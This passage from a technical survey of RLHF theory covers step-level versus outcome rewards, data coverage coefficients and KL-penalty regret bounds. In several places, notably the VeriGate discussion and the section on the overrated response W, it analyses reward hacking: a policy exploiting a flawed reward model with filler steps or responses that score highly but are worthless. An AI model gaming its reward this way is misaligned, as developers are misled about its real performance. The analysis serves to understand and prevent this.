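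A reward model can also learn to check individual steps from labels on final answers alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to reason about a solution, mark each step as right or wrong, and then judge the final answer. Training rewards the model only when that last judgement is correct, which reinforces careful checking because it makes the judgement more reliable. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find mistakes in mathematical solutions. It beat every trained step-level reward model in the comparison and prompted versions of much stronger language models, but not OpenAI's o1-mini.

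A policy trained on learned step scores can learn to exploit their errors. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts step scores with automatic checks of the final answer, which are hard to exploit if the checker is trustworthy but give no direct information about which steps helped. Errors in step scores also add up. If a correct answer earns 1 and the reward model overrates plausible filler by 0.05 per step, twenty steps of filler earn as much as a correct answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step-level feedback can make training less stable and produce needlessly long reasoning unless developers add constraints on the whole response.

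*LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose, using step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. This reduces the reliance on human or model judgement, but few other tasks have such a checker. When an AI agent browses the web or uses software, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome.

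### Which score to give a step

The share of continuations that succeed after a step estimates a Q-value, which measures how well the policy that writes the continuations does from that step on. Jia and colleagues prove that using this share as the step's reward can lead to the wrong policy, while a closely related score leads to the right one.

Let $\mu$ be any policy, $Q^\mu(s,a)$ its Q-function, and $V^\mu(s)$ the expected total reward when $\mu$ acts from state $s$ onwards. The advantage is the difference

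$$A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s),$$

or how much better the action is than what $\mu$ would do on average. If every step earns its advantage as a reward, the total for any policy $\pi$ is

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\mu).$$

The policy $\pi$ with the highest total advantage also has the highest true reward. The advantage at step $h$ is $Q^\mu(s_h,a_h)-V^\mu(s_h)$, and $Q^\mu(s_h,a_h)$ equals the reward at step $h$ plus the average of $V^\mu(s_{h+1})$. When the advantages are added up, the $V^\mu$ terms cancel on average, except for $-V^\mu(s_1)$. The average total advantage is therefore the average true total reward minus $J(\mu)$, the average of $V^\mu(s_1)$, which doesn't depend on $\pi$.

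Q-values don't cancel in this way. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, the first action earns nothing and leads to state b or state c. In state b, the second action earns 1 or 0, and in state c it earns 2/3 or 1/2. The policy $\mu$ goes to b and would take the worse action in either state. Under $\mu$, going to b therefore has a Q-value of 0 and going to c has one of 1/2.

| Trajectory | True total | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
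|---|---|---|---|
| b, better action | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b, worse action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c, better action | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |
| c, worse action | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q-values goes to c and earns 2/3, so its regret is 1/3. The first Q-value already includes the reward that $\mu$ would earn in c, and the second step counts reward from c again. The sums of advantages equal the true totals because $\mu$ earns 0.

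If solutions can vary in length, this double counting also favours longer ones. Suppose the chance of success is 90% throughout a solution. Ten steps then earn Q-values totalling 9, and twenty steps earn 18, even though the extra ten each have an advantage of zero because they don't raise the chance of success. This may be one reason step-level rewards sometimes lead to needlessly long reasoning.

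The difference between Q-values and advantages matters less if the developer uses the scores only to pick the next step from a given partial solution. The two scores then differ by the same amount, $V^\mu(s)$, for every candidate, so they give the same ranking. That ranking can be short-sighted, and in the counterexample going to c has both the higher Q-value and the higher advantage as a first action. The theorem applies to a policy that maximises the total advantage over the whole trajectory.

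In practice, advantages have to be estimated, and the errors in those estimates add up over the steps as before. Jia and colleagues bound the regret by $2H$ times the typical error in the advantage times the square root of a coverage ratio, plus any shortfall in optimisation, where $H$ is the number of steps. With 100 steps, a coverage ratio of 10 and a total reward between 0 and 1, this bound guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 only if the typical error is below 0.00016. Estimates from a few dozen sampled continuations per step have much larger errors.

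Developers can avoid much of this error for written solutions. The state after a step is just the text so far, so the advantage is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. If a developer makes one estimate for each partial solution and uses it both as the chance after one step and as the chance before the next, any error in that estimate is added once and subtracted once. These errors cancel on every trajectory, whereas those in the two-step task cancelled only on the trajectories in the data. The error on the prompt remains, but it is the same for every solution to that prompt. The error on the finished solution also remains, but an automatic check of the answer can remove it.

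Any policy can serve as $\mu$ in the theorem, but the choice affects how quickly training makes progress. If $\mu$ always fails or always succeeds, whatever partial solution it starts from, every step before the last has an advantage of zero, and the step scores add nothing to a check of the final answer. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur and colleagues argue that developers should measure progress with a separate policy, called a prover, rather than the policy being trained. Searching for solutions with their advantage model was more than 8% more accurate than with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. They also report that using the model's scores as rewards helps reinforcement learning explore.

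Their step scores come from the final results of sampled solutions, so the improvement doesn't depend on people judging individual steps. This fits Jia and colleagues' view that if step-level feedback works better in practice, the cause is probably a weakness in the training algorithms rather than a lack of information in outcome labels.

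## Does the data have to cover whole trajectories or only single steps?

Learning went wrong in the two-step task above because the data contained every action but not every combination of actions. No dataset can contain every combination in a long task, so a guarantee that requires all of them is useless. A guarantee may still be achievable if it requires only that the data contain the right actions in the right states.

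Each requirement has its own coefficient. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the data and $\pi$ the target policy. Write $d^\pi(\tau)$ for the probability that $\pi$ produces the trajectory $\tau$, and $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ for the probability that at step $h$ it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Per-trajectory and per-step coverage are then

$$C_{\text{traj}}=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\mu}(\tau)},\qquad C_{\text{step}}=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\mu}_h(s,a)}.$$

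$C_{\text{step}}$ and $C_{\text{traj}}$ both equal 1 when the data come from the target policy, and larger values mean worse coverage. Either is infinite if the target policy does something that never happens in the data. Jia and colleagues point out that $C_{\text{step}}$ can't exceed $C_{\text{traj}}$. The probability of reaching a state and taking a given action there is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that include that step. So if no trajectory is more than ten times as likely under the target policy as in the data, no single step is either.

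$C_{\text{traj}}$ can be far larger than $C_{\text{step}}$. Suppose a policy sets 20 switches one after another, each with a right and a wrong position, and the state is only the number of the next switch. If the data policy picks the right position half the time and the target policy always does, $C_{\text{step}}$ is 2. But the data policy sets all 20 switches correctly in only one of every $2^{20}$ trajectories on average, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is 1,048,576. A dataset the size of Stiennon's, with two trajectories in each comparison, would have about a 12% chance of containing even one trajectory with every switch set correctly.

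In Zhan and colleagues' sample-size formula, the squared coverage $C^2$ can be as large as $C_{\text{traj}}$. Raising $C^2$ from 10 to 1,048,576 would increase the earlier estimate of 2.3 billion comparisons to about 240 trillion.

### Two reward functions that no comparison can tell apart

Zhan and colleagues prove that good per-step coverage is not always enough, even when the total reward is the sum of single-step rewards. Their example has one state and two actions, left and right, and only the last two steps earn any reward. One reward function gives 1 for left and 0 for right at each of those steps, and the other does the reverse. In the simplest version, half the trajectories in the data end with left then right, and the rest end with right then left.

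| Last two actions | Share of the data | Total if left is rewarded | Total if right is rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, left | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At both steps the data contain each action half the time, so $C_{\text{step}}$ is 2 whichever reward function is true. $C_{\text{traj}}$ is infinite because the best trajectory never appears in them.

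Every trajectory in the data earns exactly 1 under either reward function. Labelers therefore always compare equal totals, so each label is a fair coin toss, and no number of labels can show which reward function is correct. Any policy's average totals under the two reward functions add up to 2, while the best policy for each function earns 2 under that function. The policy's two regrets therefore add up to 4 − 2 = 2, so its regret is at least 1 under one of the reward functions.

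Pessimism doesn't help either, because it ensures that the policy does no worse than the data, and the data's reward is only 1. Zhan and colleagues also give a version for $C_{\text{step}}$ between 1 and 2, in which the unavoidable regret is proportional to $C_{\text{step}}-1$.

Another theorem shows that even with enough data, the regret can be as large as a constant times $\sqrt{(C_{\text{traj}}-1)/N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons, which nearly matches the upper bound. But the theorem also holds for one-step tasks, where the per-step and trajectory coefficients are the same, so it doesn't show which of them matters in longer tasks. The case against per-step coverage therefore depends on the left-right example.

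Per-step coverage can be insufficient for learning rewards, because each label combines the rewards of all the steps in a trajectory. If the developer also has to learn how the environment responds to actions, per-step coverage is enough for that part, because the data show each change of state separately.

### Why errors usually cannot cancel

Jia and colleagues come to a much more hopeful conclusion. They begin with a dataset of $N$ trajectories, each labeled with its exact total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer fits a function that gives a reward to each step, choosing from $M$ candidates the one whose sums best match the labeled totals. If the candidates include the true reward function, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

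$$\big|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\;\le\;c\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,\log(M/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The bound contains no per-trajectory coverage, and the horizon enters only as a power. A developer could fit the step rewards on half of the trajectories, use them to label every step in the other half, and then run any algorithm designed for step-by-step rewards.

Jia and colleagues prove a similar theorem for comparisons. If total rewards lie within a range of $V$, the bound gains a factor of $Ve^{2V}$, which is about 110,000 for a range of 5. The curvature factor $\kappa$ in the bound of Zhan and colleagues is only 150 for the same range, so the two analyses differ in more than coverage. Jia and colleagues also prove a version for DPO in environments where each action has a fixed result.

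These results depend on a lemma about errors that add up along a trajectory. Let $f(s,a)$ be the reward model's error on one step and $f(\tau)$ the sum of its errors over a trajectory. The lemma states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|f(\tau)|\big]\;\le\;c\,\sqrt{H^3\,C_{\text{step}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]}.$$

The lemma requires the data policy to be Markov, meaning that it chooses each action from the current state alone. Otherwise, large errors of opposite sign could cancel on every trajectory in the data.

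Suppose the data policy reaches some state by two routes, and the reward model's errors add up to $+1$ on one route and $-1$ on the other. From that state on, the policy behaves the same way whichever route it took, so the later errors can't cancel both the $+1$ and the $-1$. Some trajectories must therefore have the wrong total, and the labels will reveal the mistake.

A small total error on the data therefore means that, at any state the data policy visits often, the errors add up to nearly the same amount on every route into that state, and likewise on every route out of it. Jia and colleagues show that the total error is therefore small on any trajectory that stays among well-visited states. The target policy seldom leaves these states, because it reaches rarely visited ones at most $C_{\text{step}}$ times as often as the data policy does.

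### A shorter proof and a smaller bound

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, replace this argument with a short calculation that reduces the factor $H^3$ to $H$. Let $g(s_h)$ be the average error still to come when the data policy continues from state $s_h$, with $g=0$ after the last step. The surprise at step $h$ is the change in the expected total error caused by that step:

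$$\Delta_h=f(s_h,a_h)+g(s_{h+1})-g(s_h).$$

When the surprises are added up, the $g$ terms cancel except for the first, so $f(\tau)=g(s_1)+\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_H$. Because the data policy is Markov, each surprise averages zero whatever happened before it. Surprises at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[g(s_1)^2\big]+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\Delta_h^2\big].$$

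Nothing on the right can be negative, so if the total error is small on the data, every surprise is small too. Each surprise involves only a state, an action and the next state. Moving from the data policy to the target policy therefore brings in only the coverage of that one step. Write $\rho_h$ for the average of the ratio $d^\pi_h/d^\mu_h$ under the target policy. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the sum gives

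$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(\tau)]\big)^2\;\le\;\Big(1+\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\rho_h-1)\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f(\tau)^2\big]\;\le\;H\,C_{\text{step}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

The original lemma bounds the average size of the error, while this one bounds only the average error, in which positive and negative errors on different trajectories can cancel. Bounding the average error is enough to bound regret, because regret depends only on averages.

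The table applies these results to the machine with switches, ignoring the constant in the original lemma. Each number in the last four columns bounds how many times larger the squared error can be under the target policy than on the data.

| Switches | $C_{\text{step}}$ | $C_{\text{traj}}$ | $H^3C_{\text{step}}$ | $H\,C_{\text{step}}$ | $1+\sum(\rho_h-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 2,000 | 20 | 11 |
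| 20 | 2 | 1.0 million | 16,000 | 40 | 21 |
| 50 | 2 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | 250,000 | 100 | 51 |

The original lemma gives a worse limit than per-trajectory coverage with ten switches, but a better one with 12 or more. The limit in the last column can't be improved for this machine, because some pattern of errors reaches it exactly. Suppose the labels are exact totals between 0 and 1, the logarithm is 100 and the target error is 0.1. With 20 switches, a bound based on per-trajectory coverage requires about 10 billion trajectories, the original lemma requires 160 million and the sharper one requires 400,000.

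The same calculation works for comparisons if both trajectories in each pair come from the data policy. A constant error no longer matters, and each label involves two independent trajectories, so the squared coverage $C^2$ is at most $H(C_{\text{step}}-1)/2$. For 20 switches this bound is 10, which is the value used to estimate 2.3 billion comparisons. The theorem of Zhan and colleagues uses $C$ itself, so it already gives the much better result whenever rewards add up over the steps and the data policy is Markov. Most of the 2.3 billion then comes from the curvature factor, and hardly any from the number of steps.

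### What the left-right dataset has to remember

The two groups' theorems are compatible because no Markov policy could have produced the left-right dataset. A policy that goes left half the time at each step, regardless of its previous action, goes left twice in a quarter of its trajectories, but the dataset contains no such trajectories. Producing it requires keeping track of the previous action and taking the opposite one.

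No number of comparisons from the actual dataset is enough to identify the true reward function, because the policy that produced the trajectories has memory. If a Markov policy had produced them, with left and right equally common at each step, 30 comparisons would be enough at least 97% of the time.

Real data can have this kind of memory. A human operator who steers too far left may then steer right to correct it. Pooling data from several policies can also create this memory. If half the trajectories come from a policy that always goes left then right, and half from one that always goes right then left, the pooled data is the left-right dataset, even though both policies are Markov.

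But pooling data from several policies is not harmful in itself. Suppose one Markov policy covers the target well and supplied a tenth of the trajectories. The average squared error on those trajectories is at most ten times the average on the whole dataset, so the bound is at most ten times larger than if all the data had come from that policy. The clips that Christiano's contractors compared were also pooled, since the policy kept changing during training. The bound for such data depends on whether some version of the policy tried enough combinations of actions.

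A developer can make any data policy satisfy the Markov assumption of Jia and colleagues by adding the policy's memory to the state, but this makes the coverage worse. If the state in the left-right task included the previous action, the rule "do the opposite" would depend only on the state. However, the data would then contain no example of going left in the state "went left last time", so $C_{\text{step}}$ would be infinite.

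Their result also requires the total reward to be a sum of per-step rewards. The upper bound of Zhan and colleagues allows a reward for the whole trajectory, which suits text benchmarks that score only complete outputs. If the reward can be any function of the trajectory, the rewards of different trajectories may be unrelated, and $C^2$ can be as large as $C_{\text{traj}}$.

Developers who choose what people compare can avoid the problem. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) learn a model of the environment from stored trajectories, use it to simulate new ones, and ask for comparisons of the simulated trajectories. In the left-right task, one comparison of left-left with right-right would point to the true reward function 88% of the time. Labelers can also compare single actions. For that case, Zhan and colleagues prove a bound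 that depends on how well the data cover states and actions, not trajectories, though they also assume that close calls between actions are rare.

### What it costs to label only the outcome

Even with good per-step coverage, one label per trajectory contains less information than a label on every step. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) works out how much harder this makes learning. In its setting, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the total over $H$ steps can be as high as $H$. Each trajectory has one noisy label, also between 0 and $H$, that equals the true total on average.

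Their algorithm fits step rewards to these labels and then chooses a policy pessimistically. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs about $H^4C_{\text{step}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to bring the regret down to $\varepsilon$, and the data only has to cover the best policy well. No algorithm can do much better in general. Ren and Xie construct tasks with $C_{\text{step}}$ at most 2 in which every algorithm needs at least a constant times $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. For labels on every step, they cite a lower bound proportional to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

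If algorithms with step labels can attain that bound, labeling only outcomes multiplies the data needed by the number of steps. To keep regret below 10% of the maximum total reward in a 20-step task, the formulas give 40,000 trajectories with outcome labels and 2,000 with step labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. This 20-fold increase is substantial, but far smaller than the factor of a million suggested by per-trajectory coverage.

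The hard tasks are much like the machine with switches. They have one state per step, two actions and nothing to learn about the environment, so exploration and poor coverage don't explain why extra data is needed. The amount does depend on noise in the labels. If the labels were exact totals, a developer could solve simultaneous equations to find the effect of all 20 switches from little more than 21 trajectories. The lower bound allows much noisier labels, such as one that is $H$ with probability equal to the total divided by $H$, and 0 otherwise.

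Comparisons are noisy too, and Ren and Xie extend their algorithm to them by replacing the fit to totals with a Bradley-Terry fit. The main term in the regret depends on horizon, coverage and sample size as before, but is multiplied by constants that describe the comparison model. They treat these constants as fixed, but such constants can grow exponentially with the horizon, as the curvature factor $\kappa$ can. With 20 steps worth up to 1 each, $\kappa$ is about 485 million, however good the per-step coverage is.

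### When only complete success counts

The outcome is not always a sum. Suppose the machine works only if all 20 switches are right, and the label records only whether it worked. A label of 0 means at least one switch was wrong, but doesn't show which. Ren and Xie prove that in such tasks the number of trajectories needed can grow in proportion to $2^H$, even with $C_{\text{step}}$ at most 2 and a deterministic environment. Their bound implies that keeping regret below 1/8 can take at least 262,144 trajectories with 20 steps, and about 275 billion with 40. If each switch had its own label, a single trajectory would show the right position of all 20.

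Mathematical reasoning has a similar structure when one wrong step ruins a solution. But the $2^H$ data requirement arises because the data policy is right only half the time at each step. A policy that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, independently, completes 36% of its attempts, so labels for whether the whole attempt succeeded are informative. The exponential requirement matters most for tasks that the starting policy almost never completes. Ren and Xie also identify outcomes other than sums for which the data requirement does not grow exponentially, provided the outcomes preserve enough of the differences between rewards at single steps.

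Poor per-step coverage can also make outcome labels far less useful than step labels. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own trajectories. The paper replaces coverage with coverability, the per-step coverage that the best possible data distribution would provide for the policy it covers worst. With either outcome labels or comparisons, the number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to coverability and a power of the horizon.

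They also construct a two-step task whose reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. A learner with step labels can solve it using about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, while one with outcome labels needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$. This is consistent with the finding that outcome labels are nearly as good as step labels only because coverability in this task is also exponentially large. Step labels, unlike outcome labels, let the learner exploit the simple form of the reward despite the poor coverage. The finding therefore applies only to tasks that some dataset could cover well.

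### Why language models are a harder case

In the token-level view, a language model's state is all the text so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. The last state and the last token together make up the whole response. Coverage at the last step is therefore the same as coverage of whole responses, and $C_{\text{step}}$ equals $C_{\text{traj}}$. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that their bounds are more useful in areas such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

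The lemma holds for language models, but it has no advantage over the standard inequality for whole responses. In the sharper version, the term for the last token includes the coverage of the entire response, and the terms for earlier tokens only add to it. So these theorems alone can't explain why RLHF works for language models.

The machine with switches would have the same problem if its state recorded every earlier setting. $C_{\text{step}}$ would double with each switch and reach about a million at the twentieth. But the developer can leave the earlier settings out of the state, because neither the data policy nor the reward for a switch depends on them. A language model's state has to include the text so far, because both the probability and the value of the next token depend on it. For example, adding "not" to a sentence can correct it or make it false, depending on the rest of the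 text.

A summary of the text could serve as a smaller state if many texts shared it. For the lemma to apply, the reference policy's next step and the reward for that step would have to depend only on the summary. That might be roughly true of some tasks, such as a calculation in which only the latest intermediate result matters, but the theorems don't establish it for ordinary responses.

Success in practice doesn't show that the condition holds either. Yuan and colleagues used their lemma to justify a training method for language models that fits one equation to each whole response. The method scored an average of 1.3 percentage points higher on six mathematics benchmarks than GRPO, a widely used alternative to PPO, when the reward came from automatic checks of the answers. Their guarantee depends on per-step coverage, which for these models is coverage of whole responses. The experiments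 didn't measure that coverage, and they used no learned reward model whose errors could spread.

Coverage of whole responses depends on how far the target policy has moved from the reference policy. If the target policy makes each of the 100 tokens in some response twice as likely, $C_{\text{traj}}$ is at least $10^{30}$. If it makes each token 10% more likely, the probability ratio for that response is about 14,000, and if it makes each token 1% more likely, the ratio is about 2.7. If it doubles the probability of ten tokens and leaves the other 90 unchanged, the ratio is 1,024.

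## Staying close to the reference policy

The KL penalty limits how far training can move the policy from the reference policy, and therefore how poorly the reference policy's data can cover the trained policy. Since 2024, theorists have based their most favourable account of RLHF on this limit. With the penalty, small reward errors cause much less regret than the older bounds allow, and the plain method does not need pessimism. How much this account explains depends on the strength of the penalty and the benchmark used to measure regret.

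### Coverage built into the penalty

Let $\eta=1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient, so a small $\eta$ means a strong penalty. Under the optimal policy, each response's probability is its reference probability times $e^{\eta\hat r(x,y)}$, divided by $Z(x)$, so $\eta$ sets how strongly training tilts the reference policy towards high scores.

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Each multiplier then lies between $1$ and $e^{\eta}$, and so does $Z(x)$, which is the average multiplier. Dividing one by the other gives

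$$e^{-\eta}\;\le\;\frac{\pi_{\hat r}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;e^{\eta}.$$

Wu and colleagues base their analysis on this lemma, which holds for every reward function in the range, however wrong. At $\eta=1$, no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Without a penalty, the optimal policy can put all its probability on a single response, so this ratio has no upper limit.

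The lemma's limit doesn't depend on the length of the response. For example, at $\eta=1$, no reward function with values between 0 and 1 can produce a policy that makes each of 100 tokens in a response twice as likely. So for language models, where per-step coverage gave no advantage, the limit comes from the penalty rather than from the structure of the task.

### Why the cost of an error is squared

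Let regret now include the penalty for both policies, and write $\pi^*_\eta$ for the policy that is optimal under the true reward minus the penalty. As shown earlier for the learned reward, the penalised objective for each prompt equals $\frac1\eta\log Z(x)$ minus $\frac1\eta$ times the divergence from the optimal policy. The same identity holds for the true reward, so the regret of the learned policy is exactly

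$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\eta\big).$$

Let $e=\hat r-r$ be the reward model's error. The two policies differ only by the factor $e^{-\eta e}$ and a normalising constant, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\eta)=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]+\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[e^{-\eta e}\big]\;\approx\;\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat\pi}(e).$$

The approximation expands the exponential to second order, where the average error cancels and only its variance remains. Dividing by $\eta$ leaves

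$$\text{regret}\;\approx\;\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat\pi}(e).$$

With $\eta=1$ and an error whose standard deviation is 0.1, the regret is about 0.005. Halving the error quarters the regret.

Suppose a prompt has two responses that the reference policy gives equally often. The better one has a true reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5, but the reward model swaps the two scores. Without a penalty, the learned policy always gives the worse response and loses 0.1. With $\eta=1$, the ideal policy gives the better response 52.5% of the time and the learned policy 47.5%. Both diverge equally from the reference policy, so the learned policy's loss is the difference in expected true reward, which is 5% of 0.1, or 0.005.

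The error is squared because it affects regret only through the difference between the two policies, which is itself proportional to the error. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, explain how earlier analyses missed this. Those analyses used the absolute size of the reward error to bound the underestimate of the benchmark and the overestimate of the learned policy separately, so they didn't account for the two mostly canceling when the policies are nearly identical.

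The approximation needs $\eta e$ to be small, but an exact version holds in general. For some policy between the learned and the ideal one, the regret is at most $\frac{\eta}{2}$ times the variance of the error under that policy. That policy also obeys the ratio lemma, so the variance of the error under it is at most $e^{\eta}$ times the variance under the reference policy. Together these give

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,e^{\eta}}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(e).$$

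Every term on the right side of the bound is either known or can be estimated from comparisons of the reference policy's responses, so using the bound doesn't require knowing the error on the learned policy's responses.

### How many comparisons the new bounds require

The variance of the reward error on the data shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. If regret is proportional to that variance instead of its square root, reaching a regret of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

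Zhao and colleagues first proved this rate for RLHF with a KL penalty. Their method collects one batch of comparisons from the reference policy and another from a partly trained policy. The size of the first batch depends on how well the reference policy's data determine the reward function, but not on $\varepsilon$, so poor coverage adds to the total number of comparisons instead of multiplying it. They also prove that on some problems every method needs at least a constant times the smaller of $\eta\log M/\varepsilon$ and $\log M/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $M$ measures the number of candidate reward functions. The fast rate is therefore possible only when the target regret is below about $1/\eta$.

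Two papers from 2025 extended the fast rates but kept safeguards. Heyang Zhao and colleagues used an exploration bonus, which raises the scores of uncertain responses so that the learner tries them, and Qingyue Zhao and colleagues used pessimism. Wu and colleagues then proved that neither is necessary. For a fixed dataset, their method fits a reward function by maximum likelihood and tilts the reference policy towards it, which is standard RLHF with exact optimisation. When the learner collects new comparisons in every round, they proved that total regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$ instead of the usual $\sqrt T$. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies $\sqrt T$ by 10 but $\log T$ by only 1.5.

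This does not contradict the four-action example, where the plain method failed without pessimism. The penalised benchmark can put much probability only on responses that the reference policy gives reasonably often. In that example's dataset, one of the two good actions appeared once and the other never. A reference policy that produced such data would rarely choose either, and with a moderate $\eta$ neither would the benchmark. The guarantee also weakens if the data cover the reference policy badly.

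For a fixed dataset of comparisons drawn from the reference policy, the theorem of Wu and colleagues requires

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{6\,\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\log(M/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The table sets the logarithm to 100, as before, and the target regret to 0.01. The third column gives the most the reference policy can fall short of the penalised benchmark before any training.

| η | Largest probability ratio | Largest regret of the reference policy | Comparisons needed |
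|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.06 | 220,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.12 | 1.2 million |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.24 | 18 million |
| 5 | 148 | 0.48 | 18 billion |
| 20 | 485 million | 0.80 | $7.7\times10^{23}$ |

At $\eta=1$, a large labelling project could collect the comparisons this result requires. The older formula, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a squared coverage of 10, gives 260 million comparisons for the same accuracy, although its benchmark is more demanding. But a regret of 0.01 is less impressive when leaving the reference policy untrained gives a regret of at most 0.12.

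The bound is useless at $\eta=20$, which corresponds to $\beta=0.05$, a standard choice for DPO according to Huang and colleagues. Replacing $e^{2\eta}$ with the $e^{\eta}$ from the simpler calculation above would still leave a factor of 485 million. Rewards also usually have a range wider than 1, and the largest ratio for a range of $R$ is $e^{\eta R}$.

It is unknown whether plain RLHF suffers from this exponential factor, and Wu and colleagues list its necessity as an open question. In their simulations, the plain method learned almost as fast as methods with exploration bonuses, but they used six actions and $\eta=1$, where the factor is small.

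For learning in rounds, the plain method has a better bound than exploration bonuses only when the penalty is strong (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026, *When Greedy Sampling Explores*). Earlier bounds for both methods included the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new response can reveal an error that all previous data missed. It can be very large for rich classes of reward functions. Wang and colleagues remove it from the bound for the plain method, leaving a regret of order $\eta e^{2\eta}\log T$ times the logarithm of the number of reward functions, where a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. With direct measurements of reward, the corresponding bound for exploration bonuses has the eluder dimension in place of $e^{2\eta}$. If that dimension were 4,000, the plain method would have the better bound up to an $\eta$ of about 4.

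Even the best method loses the fast rate when the penalty becomes weak enough. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem with $K$ actions, no prompt and noisy measurements of reward. Its algorithm uses an exploration bonus, and its regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\eta K\log^2 T$ while $\eta$ is below $\sqrt{T/K}$. Above that point, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, apart from logarithmic factors, as it would be without a penalty. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, the change comes at $\eta=10$. The paper also proves nearly matching lower bounds. Since the bound for the strong penalty grows only linearly in $\eta$, the exponential factor can be avoided when learning with a KL penalty, at least in this simple problem.

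### A benchmark that stays close too

Much of the improvement comes from changing the benchmark. In the two-response example, the learned policy falls short of the penalised ideal by 0.005, but of a policy that always gives the better response by 0.0525. The penalised ideal falls short of that policy by 0.0475, because at $\eta=1$ it barely favours the better response. Discussing their own bound, Ji and colleagues likewise warn that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may not have the best possible ordinary regret.

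A weaker penalty brings the benchmark closer to the best policy but makes coverage worse. Suppose one response is worth 1 and all others 0, and the reference policy produces the good one with probability $p$. For the penalised ideal to produce it 90% of the time, $e^{\eta}$ must be $9(1-p)/p$. If $p$ is 0.1, $e^{\eta}$ is 81 and the factor $e^{2\eta}$ in Wu's bound is about 6,600. If $p$ is 0.0001, they are about 90,000 and 8 billion.

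The fast rates are therefore most useful when the reference policy already gives good responses often, which fine-tuning on example answers helps it do. The theory explains reliable improvements close to the reference policy much better than it explains the success of Christiano's robots, which started without useful skills. The results also cover only one-step problems, and Wu and colleagues leave multi-step tasks to future work.

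### The overrated response, with a penalty

The protection can fail quickly as $\eta$ rises. The reference policy gives response W from earlier once in 10,000 tries, and W has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 10. In the least favourable case, every other response has a learned reward of 0. At $\eta=0.5$, the tilt multiplies W's probability by $e^5$, or about 148, before normalisation, and the learned policy gives W about 1.5% of the time. At $\eta=1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. W's weight is then 2.2 against a total of about 1 for everything else, so the learned policy gives W about 69% of the time.

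If the other responses' learned rewards roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, W's share falls to about 10% at $\eta=1$ and 0.4% at $\eta=0.5$. In both cases the share rises steeply once $\eta$ passes some threshold. In the least favourable case, W reaches half of all responses at $\eta=0.92$. To choose a safe $\eta$ in advance, a developer would have to know how large and how rare the worst error is.

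The quadratic formula still holds here, but the variance must be that of the error under the policies near the end of training. The error's variance is 0.01 on the reference policy's data but about 21 under the learned policy at $\eta=1$ in the least favourable case. This increase is within the ratio lemma's limit, which is $e^{10}$ instead of $e$ because the rewards now have a range of 10.

### A stronger penalty

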